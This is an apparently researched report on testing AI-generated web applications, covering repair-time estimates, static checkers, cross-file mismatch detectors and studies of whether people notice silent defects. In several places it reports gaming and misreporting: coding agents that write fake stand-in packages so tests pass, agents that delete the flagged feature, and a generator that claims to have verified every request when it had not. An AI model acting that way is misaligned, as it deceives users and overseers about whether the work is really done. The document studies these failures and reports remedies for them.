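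Pasting an error message into the chat works well when the message identifies what is missing. A silent defect produces no message to paste, so the user has to describe the symptom. The programmers Sarkar and Drosos watched usually pasted one error at a time with a request such as "Please fix it". When an application tried to connect to the wrong database, one programmer knew which setting to change and edited the environment file by hand. A beginner could have pasted the same error but might not have recognized a bad repair.

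Users may paste errors less often as agents read more of them on their own. In the project that Leith studied, 1.8% of the instructions reported a failure and none contained a pasted log, while 18.7% asked the agent to check or test something. That user worked with a command-line agent that ran the tests itself, and Tang and colleagues left such agents out of their data. A person will still need to report errors that appear only in the user's browser or on the user's computer.

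*Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes a much longer repair. A teacher and a database specialist tested an application for managing school trips, which Google AI Studio had generated from a description in Romanian. They needed three rounds of corrections and a final full test. This took them more than 56 hours, while the tool worked for 3 hours and 19 minutes.

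After the first round, the tool reported that it had implemented and verified every request, but users could still enter a birth date in the future, and the backup files did not open in Microsoft Access. In the next version, one generated script looked for a file under a different name from the one the application gave it. The specialist also found that deleting a county from the database would delete all its schools, classes and trips. Nobody had asked for this, and it would not have produced an error.

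The 56 hours reported by Mancas and Mancas and the 4.7 minutes in the TDDev comparison both measure human effort, and they differ mainly because Mancas and Mancas tested more thoroughly. They checked every form, report and extra feature, and many of their requests concerned sorting and layout. Someone who only needs the application to run would stop much earlier.

### A repair budget for 100 applications

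These rates allow a rough estimate of the work for someone who has 100 applications and wants to test each one by hand, report the failures, and test again. The estimate uses the following figures:

- Tran and colleagues have 473 workflows for 50 applications, which makes 946 for 100.
- Claude Fable 5.2 failed 16.5% of workflows in December 2026, and GPT-5.3-Codex failed 38.2% in March under a more lenient rule.
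- A person takes two minutes to carry out a workflow. This is an assumption.
- A report takes 1.6 minutes, from the 4.7 minutes for three interventions in Liang and colleagues.
- The agent repairs 89% of failures after one message and never repairs the rest, as in Mehta's study.
- Changes break 5.2% of the workflows that had passed, the rate in *EvoWeb* when agents added features.

| Step | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
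|---|---|---|
| Test all 946 workflows | 31.5 hours | 31.5 hours |
| Failures found | 156 | 362 |
| Report them | 4.1 hours | 9.5 hours |
| Still broken after the repair | 17 | 40 |
| Newly broken by the repairs | 41 | 30 |
| Test everything again | 31.5 hours | 31.5 hours |
| Report what is still or newly broken | 1.5 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Total human time | about 69 hours | about 74 hours |
| Broken workflows left at the end | about 22 | about 43 |

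The better model makes fewer than half as many errors but saves only about five hours, because a person has to test everything whichever model is used. Testing takes over 90% of the time with Claude Fable 5.2. If testing a workflow took one minute instead of two, the total would fall to about 37 hours, and testing would still account for 85% of it. The biggest saving would come from having a browser agent run the workflows and a person check only some of the results.

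Some of the figures are probably off. One broken sign-up page can make every workflow in an application fail, so there should be fewer reports than failures. The last round of repairs may also break something that nobody tests. Applications built without the benchmark's detailed prompt may need more work before testing can begin. If 38 of 100 do not run as delivered, as with the JavaScript projects in the 300-project study, debugging them at that study's 15 minutes per failed project would add 9.5 hours.

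Skipping the second test is the easiest way to shorten the work. With Claude Fable 5.2, it would save 33 hours but leave about 58 workflows broken instead of 22, including 41 that worked before the repairs.

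## What automatic checks find without running the application

Testing by hand took most of the time in the repair budget above. Static checks take seconds, so they save time wherever they can replace manual testing. They are good at finding names that don't exist anywhere, but much worse at finding names that don't match between two files, and many start-up and connection defects are mismatches of this kind.

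### Type checkers, linters and security scanners

A *type checker* works out what kind of value each name holds and reports uses that don't fit, such as text where a function needs a number. TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types, comes with a checker called `tsc`. Mypy and Pyright check Python. The room-booking application is written in plain JavaScript, so a type checker normally wouldn't run on it.

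A *linter* looks for suspicious patterns, mostly within one file. ESLint's recommended rules report any undefined name, so they can find a missing import even inside a function that runs only when someone makes a booking.

A *security scanner* looks for dangerous code. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes how Bandit turns a Python program into a tree and applies rules to it, while CodeQL stores the code in a database and traces data between functions. Scanners work well when dangerous code is present, such as a database command built from a visitor's text. But according to *SPLASH* (2026), a paper on locating flaws in generated code, a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. A scanner could easily overlook a cancellation route that doesn't check who is signed in.

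A scan does not show that the application runs, either. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) reports scans of 400 generated web applications, including eight that never started. Low counts can also mislead. The PHP applications averaged 0.6 static findings and the Node.js ones 7.3, but the dedicated PHP scanner found almost nothing, so nearly all the PHP findings came from Semgrep, a general scanner.

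In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) compared testing methods on twelve web applications written by Claude Opus 4.8. Of 75 confirmed weaknesses, static tools alone found 28, probes of the running application alone found 24, and hand testing alone found 11. Only 12 were found by more than one method. The most serious weakness was a sign-in token that anyone could forge because its secret key was in the code. Hand testing confirmed it, but no scanner reported it as exploitable.

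### Why field names and settings escape

Suppose the agent had written the booking application in TypeScript. The page could contain this:

```ts
interface Booking { id: number; hour: number; userName: string }
const bookings: Booking[] = await response.json();
```

The names on the page are blank because the back end still sends `user_name`, but `tsc` reports no error. Kent C. Dodds' *Using fetch with TypeScript* explains that `response.json()` returns a value of type `any`, because TypeScript cannot determine what a server will send. The checker accepts an `any` value wherever the code uses it, so it checks the page against the agent's description of a booking but never checks that description against the back end.

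*Avoiding anys with Linting and TypeScript*, from typescript-eslint, lists linter rules that flag unchecked `any` values, and one of them would flag the second line above. That rule would flag the line even if the names matched, so its warning is only a reason to check the real reply in the network panel.

Automatic checks miss mistakes in settings for a similar reason. By default, Vite lets TypeScript code read an environment variable of any name, so a misspelled `VITE_OFICE_NAME` passes. The `strictImportMetaEnv` option makes the checker reject names that aren't in a file the developer writes, but no check confirms that the variables in that file have values. With T3 Env, a library for TypeScript projects, the developer declares every variable in one place, and the library reports missing ones as errors.

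A tool can enforce a rule only if someone has written it in a form the tool can use. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in changes to ten open-source projects and ran nine free tools on them with default settings. Together the tools found 8, including 6 found by the Rust compiler and its linter. Most of the 23 they missed broke project-specific rules that the tools did not have, such as which part may import which. A commercial checker that had those rules found all 31. Wynter works for the company that makes the checker. Only one planted defect was in TypeScript, so the study is more informative about the value of written rules than about web applications.

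### Eight kinds of mismatch

Mothukuri and Parizi built static checks that test whether files in a project agree with each other. The checks target what they call the "patchwork problem", in which each piece of generated code is sound by itself but the pieces do not fit together. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, for 336 changes to ten established open-source projects in Python and TypeScript. They then ran the same checks on 43 public repositories that people had built mostly with AI tools.

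| Category | Example in the booking application | In 336 generations | In 43 repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol Resolution | `routes.js` imports a function that `db.js` does not contain | 2 | 62 |
| Phantom Internal API | The code calls a real function with the wrong inputs | 3 | 177 |
| Dependency Hallucination | The code imports `pg`, which the manifest omits | 3 | 474 |
| Build/Config Incoherence | The code reads `DATABASE_URL`, which no file declares | 12 | 148 |
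| Resource Coherence | The code opens a file that does not exist, or a function sometimes returns nothing | 29 | 270 |
| Control Flow Coherence | Lines after a `return` can never run | 0 | 16 |
| Cross-File Contracts | The back end sends `user_name` and the page reads `userName` | 18 | 5 |
| Security Structural | All the booking routes except one require sign-in | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 67 | 1,152 |

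The 1,152 findings were spread over 35 of the 43 repositories. The checks took a median of 47 milliseconds per file.

The detector for environment variables works in four steps:

1. Find every place where the code reads a variable, as `os.environ["KEY"]` in Python or `process.env.KEY` in TypeScript.
2. Drop the places that handle a missing value, for example with a fallback after `||`.
3. Collect the names declared in `.env`, `.env.example`, the Docker Compose file and the framework's settings.
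4. Report each remaining place whose variable is not among those names.

Mothukuri and Parizi say that every variable the detector reports will crash the program if it is absent. That is true of the Python form, but in JavaScript the value is `undefined`, and the effect depends on the code that uses it. The detector also compares only names, so it would have missed the earlier case of the address that became `undefined`, where `VITE_API_URL` was in a `.env` file but its value arrived too late. It doesn't report variables that have a fallback such as `|| 'localhost'` either, although in a container that fallback is often the fault.

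The package detector runs before the others:

1. List the packages in the manifest.
2. Go through the imports and skip the language's own modules, the project's own files and the listed packages.
3. Look up each remaining name on npm or PyPI. A name that is missing there counts as hallucinated, and one that exists counts as undeclared.

Two other detectors, for symbols and phantom APIs, start from the names that this one reports.

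### Testing the study's figures

Type checkers, tests, security scanners and simple text searches missed 65 of the 67 defects, and type checkers found the other two. The comparison leaves out installing and starting the application in a clean environment, which is the check that matters most to someone with a broken application. Mothukuri and Parizi say installing would have caught at most the three package findings. Installing alone might not catch even those, but starting the program could expose some of the 20 findings about packages, symbols, phantom APIs and settings.

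The comparison also leaves out tools built to find package errors, such as Knip, which is free. According to Knip's *Issue Types*, the tool reports packages that the code uses but `package.json` omits, and imports that can't be resolved. These checks cover much of the package category for JavaScript.

People checked those 20 findings by hand, and all were correct. The evidence is weaker for the other 47, which are in the two largest categories. Mothukuri and Parizi repeatedly adjusted the detectors for those categories to remove false alarms, so the results are little help in estimating how often the detectors would be wrong on new code.

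False alarms are a particular risk in the public repositories, where package findings are the largest category. The detector assumes that a Python import has the same name as its package, which is wrong for `yaml` and `cv2`. As published, the method could turn one correct `import yaml` into a package finding, a symbol finding and a phantom API finding for each call to the library. Mothukuri and Parizi do not describe checking any of the 1,152 findings by hand, so the findings are best treated as places to look for bugs.

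The study also reports an "incidence" of 16.1% for tasks that involve one file, 13.4% for several files and 44.6% for changes that cut across the project. These percentages are findings per generation, not the share of generations with a finding. If the 336 generations were divided in the same proportions as the tasks, the percentages correspond to 27, 15 and 25 findings, or 67 in total, but only 42 generations (12.5%) had any finding. Changes across a project do look riskier, but a single bad generation can contribute several findings.

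The low counts at the bottom of the table partly reflect how the detectors work. The contract detector needs a written description of the data, such as a schema, and many small applications, including the booking application, have none. Its 5 findings in 43 repositories are therefore weak evidence that field mismatches are rare. The sign-in detector considers groups of four or more routes, and reports an unguarded route only if at least 90% of the routes in its group are guarded. A group with an unguarded route can meet that threshold only if it has at least ten routes, so an application with fewer than ten routes could never trigger the detector.

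### Four undeclared variables in hypertropher-app

Mothukuri and Parizi's main example is hypertropher-app, a public web application built with AI tools on Next.js, a framework for React. Its 72 files passed strict type checking and the security scan, but the detectors reported 11 problems:

| Findings | What the detectors reported |
|---|---|
| 7 | Four environment variables, three for Supabase and one for Google Maps, that no file declares |
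| 1 | An import of `@vercel/analytics/next` with no matching package in the manifest |
| 2 | Functions that sometimes fail to return the value they promise |
| 1 | Code after a `return` statement |

The seven settings findings concern four variables, so they would count as four defects under the rule used earlier. The application may still work for its owner, though. According to Next.js, its standard project template tells Git to ignore `.env` files, so the developer may well have set all four variables on the original machine or with the hosting company. Someone who downloads the application would still have to work out which settings it needs, and the list of four names would help.

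The package finding may be a false alarm. The import path `@vercel/analytics/next` refers to part of the package `@vercel/analytics`, so a detector that looked for the whole path in the manifest would wrongly report the package as missing. Strict type checking normally reports an import it cannot find, so either the package was installed after all or the type check ignored errors about missing packages.

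The study describes hypertropher-app, which had 11 findings, as one of the two repositories with the most. The other, a stock-trading program called VoiceTradeWithSchwab, had 92. If 11 were the second-highest count, the 35 repositories could have had at most 466 findings in total, but they had 1,152. The typical affected repository probably had more findings than hypertropher-app.

### Packages that are present but do not load

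A static check that looks at installed packages can still miss that they don't work. *SETUPX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that set up existing Python projects automatically. One tool, EnvBench, prepared 100 projects, and 90% passed Pyright's check for missing imports. Only 38% passed when a model went into each container and tried to use the packages.

The gap is plausible because Pyright looks for a package's files without running them. An installed package may still fail because it needs a missing system library or a different version of another package. The SQLite module that failed in Mehta's containers is a similar case in JavaScript.

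The 38% probably reflects more than imports. In the full procedure, one model imports the main packages, tries commands from the README, runs the tests and lists problems, and another model checks each one. By this measure, Zhou and colleagues' own system set up 92% of projects successfully, and the weakest tool was 54 points behind, which is also 38%. The exact gap may not carry over, because the projects were existing software, not applications written by models, and the same model did the set-up and the judging. But other signs of success, such as an install command that finished without an error, also overstated the results by at least 23 points.

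### Agents that make a check pass

A check becomes less reliable when the agent's task is to pass it. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) gave agents projects that needed a package they could not obtain, for example because it was on a company's private server. The tests could pass only if the agent cheated. In nearly all the first runs, the agent tried to install the package, failed, and wrote a stand-in with the same name. The set-up systems, including Zhou and colleagues' SetupX, mostly reported success.

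A rule against stand-ins helped only partly. In SetupX, all 16 runs without the rule produced a stand-in, compared with 15 of 24 runs with it. One agent mentioned the rule, then wrote that creating the package was "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround."

Matter then built a simpler agent and tried several remedies with two models, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna. With no remedy, both cheated in all 16 runs. A tool for reporting problems made no difference by itself. When the instructions explicitly forbade stand-ins and the agent could end the run by reporting the problem, neither model cheated in any of 16 runs. The experiment covered only two impossible projects, but a user can apply the remedy by adding one sentence to the instructions: "If you cannot get a real package or key, stop and tell me; do not write a replacement."

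In the booking application, the office might have a private package that checks staff passwords. An agent without access to it could write a folder with the same name whose one function always answers "signed in". Every import would work, every test would pass, and anyone could book a room. The clean-environment test described earlier exposes a stand-in hidden in `node_modules`, because it deletes that folder. It does not expose one in the project itself. This command finds packages that the manifest takes from a local folder:

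```
grep '"file:' client/package.json server/package.json
```

Agents can also pass a check by deleting the code it flags. In Wynter's experiment, Claude Fable 5.1 reviewed and repaired the defective changes without outside help. The defect was gone in 100 of 125 runs, but in 44 of those 100 the agent had also removed the new feature, so only 56 runs (45%) were real repairs. After a repair, `git diff --diff-filter=D --name-only` lists files the agent has deleted since the last commit.

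An incomplete error report can lead a model to make an incomplete repair. In one of Wynter's cases, the checker reported one of four broken calls, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed only that call in four of five runs. Without the report, it repaired the defect every time. A request to fix a listed error should therefore also ask the model to look for the same fault elsewhere.

### Which checks to run, and in what order

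The quick checks come first because their messages name the faulty file. This one takes the variable search from the start-up checklist and compares its results with the settings files, as Mothukuri and Parizi's detector does. It also covers the Vite variables that their published method leaves out:

```
cd room-booking
grep -rhoE "(process|import\.meta)\.env\.[A-Z0-9_]+" \
  client/src server --exclude-dir=node_modules \
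  | sed 's/.*\.//' | sort -u > /tmp/used.txt
grep -hoE "^[A-Z0-9_]+" client/.env server/.env.example \
  | sort -u > /tmp/declared.txt
comm -23 /tmp/used.txt /tmp/declared.txt
```

The check prints the variables that the code reads but neither settings file declares. Variables that the tools supply themselves, such as `NODE_ENV` and Vite's `PROD`, are false alarms.

| Order | Check | What it finds | What it leaves uncovered |
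|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ESLint, set up for browser or Node.js code | Missing imports | Packages and settings |
| 2 | `npx knip` in each half, after `npm install` | Undeclared packages, wrong file paths, and start commands that use an undeclared tool such as nodemon | Whether the package is the right one and whether it loads |
| 3 | The command above | Settings that no file declares | Wrong values, and values that arrive after the build |
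| 4 | `npx tsc --noEmit`, for TypeScript projects | Calls that do not fit the function they use | Replies from the back end |
| 5 | Install, build and start in a clean environment | Most of what stops the application from starting | Silent defects, and stand-ins inside the project |
| 6 | Workflows in a browser, with a look at the database | Connection and behaviour defects | Anything the workflows leave out |
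| 7 | A security scanner and `npm audit` | Dangerous code, and packages with known weaknesses | Missing permission checks |

Step 2 can still help a project that passes step 5, because Knip reports undeclared packages that the clean-environment test misses, such as `body-parser` in an Express project.

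## Whether people notice the defects without testing

Static checks miss most silent defects, so people have to notice them. They may not check at all, may read the code or an explanation of it without seeing the fault, or may use the application casually and never run into it. The evidence differs for each of these, and success at one is a poor guide to success at the others, since someone can read the code carefully and still miss a fault that appears on the first click.

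### How many people check

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, collected 101 blog posts, forum threads and articles about vibe coding and coded the behaviour they described. Of the coded passages, 132 concerned checking:

| What the passage describes | Passages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping checks, because the code runs | 48 | 36% |
| Testing or editing by hand | 38 | 29% |
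| Trusting the code uncritically | 24 | 18% |
| Leaving the checking to the AI | 13 | 10% |
| Sending errors back instead of debugging | 6 | 5% |
| Running the code once to see if it works | 2 | 2% |
| Failing to check because the code is too confusing | 1 | 1% |

The 36% is a share of passages coded from accounts, not a share of users or a measure of observed behaviour. One article could supply several passages, and some came from reporters describing other people. Fawzy and colleagues also left out accounts by experienced developers who reviewed the code carefully, because they did not count that as vibe coding. The percentages therefore can't show how common checking is among everyone who builds software with a model.

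The people counted here as "skipping" did no structured testing or review and relied on whether the code ran. Most of them had presumably opened the application, so they were depending on casual use to reveal any defects.

The same researchers then surveyed 162 vibe coders in *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026), with equal numbers of professional developers, novices and people without programming training. About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it, and only the untrained group included people who said they never check. In all three groups, the typical respondent agreed that such code sometimes looks correct but behaves incorrectly, so the untrained users seem to know the risk. When code failed, however, they were more likely than professionals to send the error back to the model, and more likely than either other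 group to give up because they could not understand the code.

How much people programmed without AI predicted how often they checked. After controlling for that and for two measures of vibe coding experience, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. The group labels were also unreliable. Of the 96 respondents the researchers could match to a screening questionnaire from four weeks earlier, 25 had put themselves in a different group then.

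Developers' checks of AI-generated code can be superficial. In a survey of 116 developers in Bangladesh (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*), 25.0% said they read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Another 44.8% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skimmed it or ran it straight away. The most common check was to run the code and look at the output (73.3%), while 26.7% used unit tests. About one in ten developers with up to seven years of experience read every line, compared with about half of those with eight years or more.

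Nearly all of these developers (99.1%) had at some point accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. One such case was enough to count, so the figure doesn't measure how often this happens. Those who said they read code more carefully reported fewer such bugs (a rank correlation of −0.53). But both answers were self-reported, and people who claim to be careful may also be slow to admit mistakes.

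Project records avoid the problem of self-reports. A *pull request* is a proposed change that others can review before it becomes part of a project. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 84.0% of the pull requests that agents wrote for popular repositories had no recorded review or only reviews by other agents. These records miss people who read a change without commenting, so people probably looked at more than the remaining 16%.

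Test files are weaker evidence still. Hora, Montandon and Petrillo (2026), in *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?*, examined 335 GitHub projects whose creators call them vibe-coded:

| Projects | Share with test files |
|---|---|
| All 335 vibe-coded projects | 52.8% |
| Vibe-coded, in JavaScript or TypeScript | 40.0% |
| Vibe-coded, created in February or March 2025 | 18.2% |
| Vibe-coded, created in October or November 2026 | 72.2% |
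| Comparison group, similar in language, age and popularity | 57.0% |
| Popular projects in the same languages | 91.6% |

Vibe-coded projects have tests about as often as other small projects do. The rise since 2025 may reflect changes in agents more than in people, because many agents now write tests without being asked. Hora and colleagues did not assess the quality of the tests, and the presence of a test file doesn't mean that anyone ran it. Only 101 of the 335 projects (30%) mentioned tests in their settings for automatic runs.

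### Judging an explanation of the code

Someone who can't read code can still read the agent's account of what it did. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested how well people can judge code from such an account under favourable conditions. They recruited ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience of programming or data science. Each read explanations of eight analyses of sales and marketing data for an imaginary television company. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and ran the code, then explained its methods and results, and the researchers corrected any explanations that did not match the code.

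Participants had good reason to be suspicious, because a highlighted note on each task warned that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. They had to restate the method in their own words before listing the shortcomings. The three who did best received a $6 bonus on top of the $8 base pay.

They still missed a lot. Many flaws were noticed by only one person, none was caught consistently, and everyone missed some that could have led to bad business decisions.

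| Flaw in the analysis | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| It tested a price of $1,000 when the task was to find the best price from $800 to $1,200 | 5 of 10 |
| It explained sudden peaks in sales without considering the season | A minority |
| It never considered raising advertising or other factors above their past levels | None |
| It left useful factors out of the data it prepared | None |

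Participants were better at finding wrong statements than missing ones. None of the flaws in the last three rows requires technical knowledge to understand, but to notice them a reader has to think of something the text does not mention.

In a second survey, with 18 new participants, the researchers broke each explanation into numbered steps. Eight of nine people noticed that only one price had been tested. When each step also listed two alternative methods, only four of nine did. The alternatives seemed to help on half of the tasks and get in the way on others, and the groups were too small to show why. Clear steps help with a simple flaw, but neither format made people reliable at noticing defects.

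The experiment concerned data analysis, so its rates may not apply to web applications, but the pattern probably does. Missing features were the largest group of failures in Vibe Code Bench, and an agent's closing message is unlikely to mention a feature the agent left out. If the message says that staff can book a room and see the day's list, few readers will ask what happens when two people want the same hour. Having the agent repeat the original request line by line, and say where in the application to see each line working, may make omissions easier to notice, although no study has tested this.

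The experiment did not test whether people notice defects in the code itself, because participants never saw any code. In one of the researchers' examples, the code uses a function name that the model made up, while the explanation beside it reads normally. Someone reading only the explanation would also miss an undeclared package or a misspelled field name.

### Judging the code itself

Programmers are better at noticing defects, but not reliably so. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six tasks in which a coding agent wrote one function from a written description. Two of the six functions were correct, two had a defect that made them fail the supplied checks, and two passed the checks despite a silent defect. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the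 agent. The instructions said that the supplied checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A person's confidence that code looks fine is therefore weak evidence that it has no defects.

| Self-rated Python skill | Participants | Silent defects fixed |
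|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The share fixed varied widely by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Part of that gap must be repair time, so the figures don't show that participants would have found the rest with five more minutes of reading.

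Seeing one failure did not make people more careful for long. Overall, participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. They fixed 12 of 24 when the silent defect came in the task right after the failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The groups are small, but the drop fits what one regular AI user told the researchers in an earlier interview, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." If that is typical, people will check less as models improve and will miss a larger share of the remaining defects.

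Labelling code as AI-generated makes people look at it longer, but whether they find more defects is unknown. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners reviewing short Python files. People had written all the code, but some of it was labelled as AI-generated. Reviewers spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled parts. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers took as a sign of thoroughness, stayed about the same. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not measure how many the reviewers found.

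No published experiment seems to have asked people to find the defects in a multi-file web application without running it. The closest is by Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants may have noticed more than the 39% of defects they fixed. But each participant had only one function to examine, a full list of its requirements and the means to run it. Someone who only reads a web application has dozens of files to examine and often no written requirements. That person probably notices a smaller share of the defects, but this is an inference.

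One reason to expect a lower rate is that the evidence of a defect is often in a different file from the one that looks relevant. This is the code in the room-booking application that saves a booking:

```js
// server/routes.js
router.post('/api/bookings', async (req, res) => {
  const { roomId, date, hour, name } = req.body;
  try {
    const { rows } = await pool.query(
      `INSERT INTO bookings (room_id, date, hour, name)
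       VALUES ($1, $2, $3, $4) RETURNING id`,
      [roomId, date, hour, name]
    );
    res.status(201).json(rows[0]);
  } catch (err) {
    if (err.code === '23505') {
      return res.status(409).json({ error: 'Already booked' });
    }
    throw err;
  }
});
```

A reader could reasonably conclude that the application refuses double bookings, because the code has a reply for them. The code `23505` is the one PostgreSQL sends when a new row breaks a rule that values must be unique. But PostgreSQL applies such a rule only if `schema.sql` contains it:

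```sql
UNIQUE (room_id, date, hour)
```

Without that line, PostgreSQL accepts both bookings and the code for the "Already booked" reply never runs. Nothing in `routes.js` is wrong, so the reader has to open the other file and notice that a line is missing. Virk and Liu's participants found this kind of flaw hardest to notice.

### Reading with help from tests

An older experiment suggests that people judge code much better when they have specific results to consider. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024), 15 programmers had to pick the correct function from five suggestions, or say that none was correct. Four were faulty functions that GPT-3.5 had written, and the fifth was the reference solution to the exercise. With only the suggestions, the programmers were right 40% of the time. When an assistant first showed them two tests, each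 with an input and an expected result, and asked whether each test should pass, they were right 84% of the time and did not take significantly longer.

The assistant also removed the suggestions that contradicted their answers, so some of the gain came from having fewer candidates. In a third version, participants had to supply the expected result themselves. They were right 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant gain. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from zero. Everyone who saw the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the answer 0 agreed with it, but half of those who had to work out the answer said 3.

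For a web application, this suggests asking the agent for a list of specific situations and their results, and approving or correcting each one. It is easier to recognise that "Ben tries to book the hour that Ada has, and the application accepts" is wrong than to think of the situation without help. The user still has to give the approved list back to the agent as tests, because approval does not show that the application behaves that way.

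Marking suspicious code for the reader does not always help. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), 30 programmers corrected code with different parts highlighted. Highlighting the words to which the model had assigned the lowest probability gave no benefit. Highlighting the parts that other programmers had tended to edit sped up the work, but those programmers had to correct the same code first.

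### What casual use reveals

Many people judge an application only by using it. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, and several said they checked only the visible result unless something failed. Whether that is enough depends on how visible the defect is on the page.

Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCheck*, give the most useful examples. They had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable, a commercial website builder, each create four small applications and then change them in three further steps. Before generating anything, the researchers wrote down what each application should do. They then checked every version by hand and found 23 distinct failures. No application and no system was free of them. The researchers sorted the failures into five groups, and the last column of this table adds what a casual user would have to do to see an example of each:

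| Group | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Surface-level correctness | Clicking a small picture opened a different picture | One click |
| Missing implied functionality | An archive area invited users to drop cards there, but only a separate button worked | Dragging a card |
| Breaking changes after modification | Cards stopped showing their status after a redesign | Remembering the earlier version |
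| Incomplete persistence | Favourites moved to other pictures after a reload | Reloading and comparing |
| Dropped constraints | A speaker could be in two time slots, although an earlier request had ruled this out | Trying to break the rule |

The last column is an inference from the researchers' descriptions. A casual user would probably find the first failure within a minute and might never find the last, which is the same kind of defect as a double booking. The researchers found all the failures because they could compare the application with written expectations.

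Casual users also miss controls that do nothing unless they press them. Most applications had such controls, as described in an earlier section. Even people following the same script disagreed on about one step in ten, so two casual users can easily form different opinions of the same application.

FlowCheck is a tool for people who can't read code. The user clicks on parts of the running page to state an expectation, for example that pressing "Apply" should change the total. The tool turns the expectation into a static check that follows the data through the code. Vir and colleagues leave a user study to future work, so it is unknown whether vibe coders would state the right expectations.

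The researchers wrote 14 to 21 expectations for each of four applications, modelled on Amazon, Twitter, Airbnb and Slack, and then planted defects with an agent's help that broke 30 of those expectations. FlowCheck reported all 30, with no false alarms. This shows that translating expectations into checks works, but the defects broke only expectations that the researchers had already written, and a real user's list would have gaps. The tool also can't fully check pages built with React, which rules out the room-booking application.

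The same evaluation gives some idea of what happens when people leave the checking to an AI. It tested how well Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini Pro could find the bugs by reading the code. Claude did best, finding 26 of 30 when given a list of the requested features and a checklist of unusual cases. Most of the other results were far lower. The models were good at finding faults within one block of code but poor at finding those that involved two functions. Sometimes a model found a planted defect but dismissed it, in one case calling the faulty branch "dead code, not a defect". Each figure comes from a single run, and stronger models have since appeared.

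### Where each defect becomes visible

The next table applies these findings to the room-booking application. "Screenshot" means a picture the agent supplies from its own sandbox, which already has the necessary packages and settings. The entries are inferred from how each defect behaves, since no experiment has measured how often people notice these defects.

| Defect | What a reader would have to notice in the code | Visible in the screenshot? | When the application shows it |
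|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared package | An import that the manifest lacks | No | First run in a clean environment, usually |
| Hallucinated package | A name that the registry lacks | No | Installation, unless somebody has registered the name |
| Missing import inside a function | A name that nothing loads | No | The first time the function runs |
| `DATABASE_URL` not set | A variable that the README does not mention | No | First run, usually |
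| `VITE_API_URL` supplied after the build | Settings that look correct but take effect too late | No | First run, when the list of rooms fails to load |
| Wrong port in the `cors` line | A port that differs from the page's | No | First run, when the list of rooms fails to load |
| `user_name` read as `userName` | Two spellings in two folders | Yes, as a blank, if the picture includes a booking | The first time a booking appears in the list |
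| Dead "Book" button | A button with no function behind it | No | When somebody presses it |
| No way to cancel | Nothing, since the code is absent | Only to someone who looks for the control | When somebody wants to cancel |
| Invented data | A fixed list where a database query should be | No | After a booking and a reload |
| Access rule too strict | A rule that makes sense until a second user signs in | No | Only with two accounts |
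| Double bookings allowed | A line missing from `schema.sql` | No | Only when somebody books a taken hour |

A screenshot can show a poor layout but reveals almost none of the defects on this list. Running the application for the first time in a clean environment is a better way to find installation and start-up defects than reading the code, because it needs no skill and usually produces an error. Reading the code is better for finding invented data, which looks convincing on the page but is obvious to anyone who opens the right file.

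As models improve, the defects that take the most deliberate action to notice will probably make up more of the total, since the strongest model in *EvoWeb* seldom produced crashes or build errors. A smooth first run therefore rules out a smaller share of the likely defects with a strong model than with a weak one.

Someone who is not going to write a test script can still add four actions to a casual look:

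1. Save something and reload the page. This exposes invented data and anything that the application stores incorrectly.
2. Sign in as a second user and look at the same day. This exposes access rules that hide too much or too little.
3. Try one thing that the request forbids, such as booking a taken hour. This exposes missing rules.
4. Undo something, for example by cancelling a booking, and check that the hour is free again. This exposes missing features and data that the application fails to update.

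These checks take a few minutes, and together they would expose the last four defects in the table. In the *FlowCheck* applications, they would also have caught the lost favourites and the speaker in two time slots. They would not have caught the cards that lost their status, because a user could recognise that defect only by knowing what the page had shown before.
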